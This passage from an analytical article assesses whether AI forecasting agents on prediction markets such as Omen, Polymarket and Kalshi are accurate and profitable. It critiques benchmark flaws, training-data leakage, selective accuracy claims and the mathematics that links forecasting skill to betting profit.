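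This is a serious problem for a betting agent, which can only make money when it disagrees with the market price and is right. The benchmark penalizes every disagreement, so it can catch an agent that returns nonsense but can't show whether an agent forecasts better than the market. The benchmark script in the agent repository has this limitation because it uses open Manifold markets.

A smaller fault is that the squared-error function sums the squared errors for all outcomes. On a yes-or-no question, this gives double the usual Brier score, so its scores may not be comparable with those published elsewhere.

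The report's entries for "precision for yes" and "precision for no" also run the same calculation. Precision for Yes should be the share of Yes forecasts that turn out right, and precision for No should be the share of No forecasts that do. In the printed code, both entries call the same function with the same inputs and take the first number it returns. The two recall entries, which should give the share of actual Yes or No outcomes that the agent forecast correctly, both take the second number. The Yes and No figures will therefore always match, and readers can't tell from the report whether an agent does well on one side and badly on the other.

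The sample size matters too. The example on PyPI uses ten Manifold markets, and flipping a coin would get at least seven right 17% of the time. Distinguishing an agent with 65% accuracy from one with 60% with reasonable reliability takes about 1,500 questions per agent, or fewer if both answer the same ones.

### Testing on the past

Resolved questions provide real outcomes, but the answers are already online. The module therefore gives the agent a cut-off date, the day the market was created, and the agent must use no evidence from after that date. The module doesn't enforce the cut-off, so each developer has to write a version of the forecasting function that obeys it. If a developer does this carelessly, the agent can read the result.

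The cut-off also makes the comparison with the crowd unfair. The agent forecasts with what was known on the market's first day, but the module compares its forecast with the probability stored for the resolved market. If that probability is the last trading price, the crowd has had weeks of extra news. The code includes a proposal to add later cut-offs.

FutureSearch, a company that evaluates forecasting systems, enforces cut-off dates on the server, so no search tool can return documents published after the cut-off. It also compares systems by the difference in their scores on each question, because an average score depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In its tests, systems ranked similarly on past and live questions.

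Restricting searches does not remove what a model learned in training. If its training data runs to June, the model may reproduce the outcome of a question that resolved in March instead of forecasting it. In a 2026 evaluation, FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 5 for this by asking it about recent events, and concluded that the model's usable knowledge faded around March, well before the dates from which it had to forecast. FutureSearch also looked for a larger advantage on questions close to the training period and for an unusual number of near-certain forecasts, and found neither. Gnosis's module has no such checks, so a developer has to choose questions that resolved after the model's training ended.

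### Published results

There appear to be no published results from this module for Gnosis's own agents. Gnosis's figure of around 65% accuracy for its best agents comes from live markets.

The nearest substitute is a benchmark from Olas, which tests its own forecasting tools on Autocast, a research collection of forecasting questions that resolved by 2022. On its undated leaderboard, a tool called prediction-with-research-bold, running on a version of the open model Mixtral 8x7B, scored 0.7831, which is probably its accuracy. The next two figures in the entry are 246 and 311. If these are correct answers and questions answered, the accuracy would be 79.1%, which doesn't match the score, so either the columns mean something else or the entry contains an error.

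Olas warns that the models may have seen some of the answers in training, and recommends the benchmark for comparing tools rather than for estimating their accuracy on new questions. The questions also favor well-documented events, because Olas kept only questions with at least five working source links.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, tools that read web pages were often less accurate than tools that didn't. Olas reports that an update raised the accuracy of the web-reading tools by 4 or 5% and mostly removed this gap. Poor page extraction could explain the earlier result, but the models' training data may also have contained the answers already, leaving little to gain from reading. Claude still did worse with web pages after the update, but it answered 303 questions with them and only 218 without, so the larger set may have included harder questions.

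## What the live betting record shows

Gnosis appears to have published only one accuracy figure for its own agents: around 65% for the best of them, in its July 2024 announcement of Gnosis AI. The announcement linked to a public dashboard on Dune, a site for analyzing blockchain data. The dashboard also tracked agents from Olas and Agentcoin. The announcement didn't include the number of bets behind the figure, the period it covered, the stakes, the profits or the base rate.

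Later publications add little. The agent repository's front page recommends the "omen-ai-agents" dashboard for following the agents' bets. Gnosis's overview of the agents lists profit and loss, accuracy and bet statistics among the data available to developers, so Gnosis evidently collects the missing numbers. But its July 2025 article on AI agents gave only activity counts, such as 8.2 million transactions by Olas's agents. Gabriel Fior of Gnosis presented the team's forecasting research at EthCC that month, but the programme entry contains no results. There also appear to be no published scores for the agents Gnosis built for Metaculus tournaments.

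### The public store of forecasts

Outsiders could fill some of these gaps. Agents upload their forecasts to a contract called OmenAgentResultMapping, which Gnosis (2024) lists with an index that anyone can query. A Gnosis AI developer wrote in the forum discussion of Venky and colleagues that the stored forecasts would also feed more detailed statistics on Dune.

An outsider can check an agent by collecting each stored probability, the question's outcome, and the market price just before the agent bet. These are enough to calculate Brier scores for the agent and the market on the same questions. The blockchain dates every entry, so nobody can quietly revise a forecast once the answer is known. An outsider could also replay the forecasts with different betting rules to see whether an agent lost money because of its forecasts or its stakes. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) uses this kind of replay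 to test an agent's trading while keeping the forecasts fixed.

The store contains only the forecasts that an agent uploads, so a developer could leave out a bad run. Gnosis's list also displays one address for the contract but links to another, perhaps because the team deployed it twice, so a careful check would cover both. Other agents can copy a forecast as soon as it appears. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) avoids this with a commit-reveal system. An agent first publishes a scrambled version of its forecast, which fixes the number without disclosing it, and reveals the number later.

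### Whether 65% accuracy is profitable

An agent that buys the same number of tokens on every question makes money only if its accuracy is higher than the average price it pays. Before fees, its return is a/m − 1, where a is its accuracy and m is the average price in dollars. At 65% accuracy, it loses 7% if the average price is 70 cents and gains 8% if it is 60 cents. With a 2% fee, it breaks even at 63.7 cents.

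If the agent instead stakes the same dollar amount on each bet, accuracy above the average price may not be enough to make a profit. Suppose it makes 20 bets of $1, ten at 80 cents and ten at 40 cents, an average price of 60 cents. It wins all ten of the expensive bets and three of the cheap ones. Its accuracy is 65%, but it gets back exactly the $20 it staked.

An agent can also reach 65% accuracy without any skill. In an accurately priced market, tokens that cost 65 cents win 65% of the time, so an agent that always buys the favorite at that price will be right 65% of the time and break even before fees. The library's default strategy, which ignores the price, could easily produce this result.

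Answering No every time would also give 65% accuracy if 35% of questions resolved Yes. Omen appears to have no published base rate, but it could well be that low, because questions about current events often ask whether something new will happen within days, and usually it doesn't. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) includes a base-rate comparison, which Gnosis's figure lacks. It gives each model only the question, for 3,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from more than 600,000 resolved Polymarket markets, and compares the model's Brier score with that of a forecaster who knows only the base rate.

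Selecting the best agents raises the figure further. If ten agents each have a true accuracy of 60% and make 100 independent bets, the best will score about 67% on average through luck alone. With 1,000 bets each, the best would average about 62%. Gnosis's 65% could therefore come from agents that are no better than the rest, depending on how many bets they made.

### Thin markets and other agents

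Even a skilled agent can't earn much in a small pool. Suppose a pool holds ten Yes tokens and ten No tokens, so Yes costs 50 cents, and the agent knows that the true chance of Yes is 65%. Its most profitable bet is $3.63, which raises the price to 65 cents and has an expected profit of 46 cents before fees. A second agent with the same forecast could then expect no profit from betting. A 10-cent bet at the original price would earn about 3 cents on average, less than the 11.5 cents that a typical GPT-4 Turbo forecast would cost at the benchmarking module's prices.

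Olas describes a system on Omen in which agents create the markets, fund them, trade in them and close them, "eliminating human participation". GnosisDAO's subsidy is important to such a system because, without one, agents that bet only against each other must lose money on average after fees, however good their models are. Venky also said the first version of Omen had shown that liquidity providers need large trading volumes to make a profit.

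An agent that profits on Omen may therefore only be better than the other agents there. That would still be a skill, but the agent might not profit on Polymarket, where many more people with money at stake set the prices.

### Olas's figures for Omen

Olas's trading agents have bet on Omen since July 2023. Olas built them separately from Gnosis's agents, so their results aren't evidence about Gnosis's library. But they face similar questions in the same thin markets, and Olas has published more about them.

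In a November 2024 case study, Olas (2024) claimed 79% accuracy, more than 300 daily active agents and more than 340,000 transactions a month. Olas didn't say how many forecasts the accuracy figure covered or whether the agents made money. Olas' *Q4 2025* (2025) reported that "selected" trading agents had reached up to about 74% accuracy, but this figure has the same selection problem as Gnosis's 65%.

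The latest and most useful company figure is an average accuracy of 68% over the 30 days to mid-June 2026, from Olas' *Introducing the Agent Economy Explorer* (2026). Accuracy here means the share of predictions that matched the markets' final outcomes. An average of 375 agents a day made about 521,000 transactions in that period. These include payments for research and the collection of winnings, so the number of bets was much smaller.

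The questions and the method of counting may have changed, so the fall from 79% to 68% doesn't show that the agents got worse. In the meantime, Olas had upgraded the agents with GPT-4.1, a ranking of forecasting tools and a filter for markets, according to its *Prediction Trader is Now Omenstrat* (2026). Olas' daily accuracy record starts only in late 2025, so it can't confirm the earlier claim. At 68% accuracy, an agent that buys the same number of tokens in each bet makes money only if it pays less than 68 cents per token on average, and Olas doesn't give the average price.

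### Polystrat's first month

Olas launched Polystrat, an agent that trades on Polymarket for its owner, on 9 February 2026. CoinDesk reported its early results on 15 March in *AI agents are quietly rewriting prediction market trading*, using figures from the team behind Polystrat. The agents had made more than 4,200 trades, the best trade had returned 376%, and over 37% of the agents were in profit. David Minarsch, chief executive of Valory, which develops Olas, said less than half that share of human traders were in profit.

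The best trade is weak evidence of skill, because anyone who buys a token at 21 cents and wins earns a 376% return. The 37% figure also means that almost 63% of the agents had not made a profit, and the report doesn't give their combined result.

The comparison with humans is weak too, because the share of traders in profit depends heavily on what they buy and how often. Suppose traders with no skill each make ten $1 bets at 90 cents in an accurately priced market. They profit only if all ten bets win, which happens 35% of the time. If Polystrat's agents mostly bought favorites and had made few bets, having 37% of them in profit would be unremarkable. Human accounts may also have traded for much longer and lost more to fees.

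The Polymarket account *olas-atatakai* won 66.3% of its 107 trades but still lost money overall. It was down 3.1%, or about $6, according to the tracking site Accrue. Its name suggests that it is an Olas agent, but this is unconfirmed.

### How an accurate forecaster can lose money

Gu, Kagan and colleagues (2026), in *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?*, work out how forecasting skill relates to profit. They recommend a betting rule for each way of scoring forecasts. With the Brier score, the agent buys tokens in proportion to the gap between its forecast, p, and the market price, q. On a yes-or-no question it buys 2(p − q) Yes tokens, or No tokens if the number is negative. If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, its profit, before fees and price impact, is

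2(p − q)(y − q) = (q − y)² − (p − y)² + (p − q)²

The first two terms on the right are the market's squared error minus the agent's. The last term is the squared difference between their probabilities, so it is never negative. An agent with a better Brier score than the market will therefore make money with this rule if price impact and fees are small enough.

An agent can also profit when its Brier score is worse than the market's. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, a Yes token costs 50 cents, the agent forecasts 90% and the true chance is 60%. The agent's expected Brier score is 0.33 and the market's is 0.25. But the agent is right that Yes is underpriced, so it buys 0.8 Yes tokens, and its expected gain is 8 cents.

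On Omen, part of this advantage disappears. Gu and colleagues prove that when a trader moves an automated market maker's price all the way to its own forecast, the price impact exactly cancels the disagreement term. The trader then profits on average only if its forecast scores better than the price under the scoring rule that corresponds to the pool's formula. A bet too small to move the price much keeps more of the disagreement term but earns little money.

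With other betting rules, an agent can forecast better than the market and still lose money. Suppose an agent bets $1 on each of ten questions priced at 50 cents. On nine it forecasts 52% when the true chance is 44%, and on the tenth it forecasts 90% when the true chance is 95%. Its expected Brier score is much better than the market's because of the tenth question. But on average it would lose $1.08 on the first nine bets and gain only 90 cents on the last. If it instead staked one cent for each percentage point between its forecast and the price, it would gain about 34 cents on average. The library's expected-value strategy has this weakness because its stake is constant.

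Kelly betting can fail because it treats the agent's forecast as the true probability. In a three-outcome example, the prices are 80, 10 and 10 cents, the forecast is 64%, 32% and 4%, and the true chances are 10%, 10% and 80%. The forecast is slightly better than the prices, but a Kelly bettor would lose 28% of its money on average. This happens even with the textbook formula, which has none of the errors in the library's code.

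### Tests on real market prices

Gu and colleagues then tested their rules on 94,453 forecasts by 18 models for events on Polymarket and Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. They simulated the bets at the prices quoted at the time and assumed the bets didn't move those prices. The table gives some of the results. A positive score gap means the model forecast better than the market, and B marks one of several prompts.

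| Model | Score gap | Simulated return | Rule for sizing bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | +38.9% | Brier |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% | Brier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% | Brier |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | +16.8% | Brier |
| GPT-5.2 (B) | −0.044 | −4.4% | Logarithmic |
| Llama 4 | −0.115 | −4.9% | Logarithmic |
| DeepSeek R1 | −0.140 | −5.4% | Logarithmic |

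The last three rows use each model's full history and a more cautious rule for large disagreements, so they aren't strictly comparable with the first four. Even so, the newest models slightly outperformed the market, and the older ones did much worse. The returns for the best models probably overstate what large bets would earn, because large bets would move the price.

The team also gave Gemini 3 $200 to bet on Kalshi for 26 days in April and May 2026. It ended with $360.67, a gain of 80% after paying $26.31 in fees. It won only 50.9% of the time, less often than the Polymarket account above that lost money. Without its three best and three worst trades, the return was 24%, so much of the profit came from a few trades. The team presents the trial as a test of whether its method still works with real trading costs, but the trial is too short to show that the profit would last.

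Live results were worse in *Prediction Arena* (2026), which let models choose and size their own bets with real money. Six leading models started with $10,000 each on Kalshi, and all lost between 16% and 31% over 57 days. From 9 February to 9 March 2026, the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they searched for markets themselves. The same models are unlikely to be much better forecasters on one site than on the other, so market selection and trading must have made much of the difference. This supports Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's objection that profit depends on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as forecasting skill.

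Gu and colleagues point to a similar gap on Prophet Arena, a benchmark that turns AI forecasts into simulated bets on real markets. On its 2025 leaderboard, several models beat the market's forecasts but all of them lost money.

*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested forecasting alone. Four models with web access forecast all 104 matches before they were played, so none could have learned the results in training. The market had a Brier score of 0.469 and the best agent 0.471, a negligible difference. These scores apparently add up the errors for every outcome of a match, so they are higher than scores for yes-or-no questions. The agents' probabilities were mostly close to the market's. In the knockout rounds, both the market and the agents picked the team that went through in 24 of 32 matches.

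In the tournament, favorites priced at about 48% won 62% of the time, and those priced at about 62% won 78% of the time. Anyone who backed these favorites would have made money, but a record this short can mislead, so it would be rash to expect the same at the next World Cup.

### What this means for agents built on 2024 models

The original prophet agents would probably lose money on Polymarket or Kalshi. The main agent's model, GPT-4o, came out before DeepSeek R1, which forecast far worse than the market in Gu and colleagues' data. Web research might narrow the gap, but the World Cup agents could also search the web, and they only matched the market.

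With a current model, a prophet agent might forecast about as well as a busy market. To profit from that, it would also need a better rule for sizing its bets. Omen is harder to judge because its prices come from thin trading among agents and may be much easier to beat. A 2024 agent could have made money there, especially if its rivals were weaker. To find out, someone would need to compare its stored forecasts with the prices it paid.
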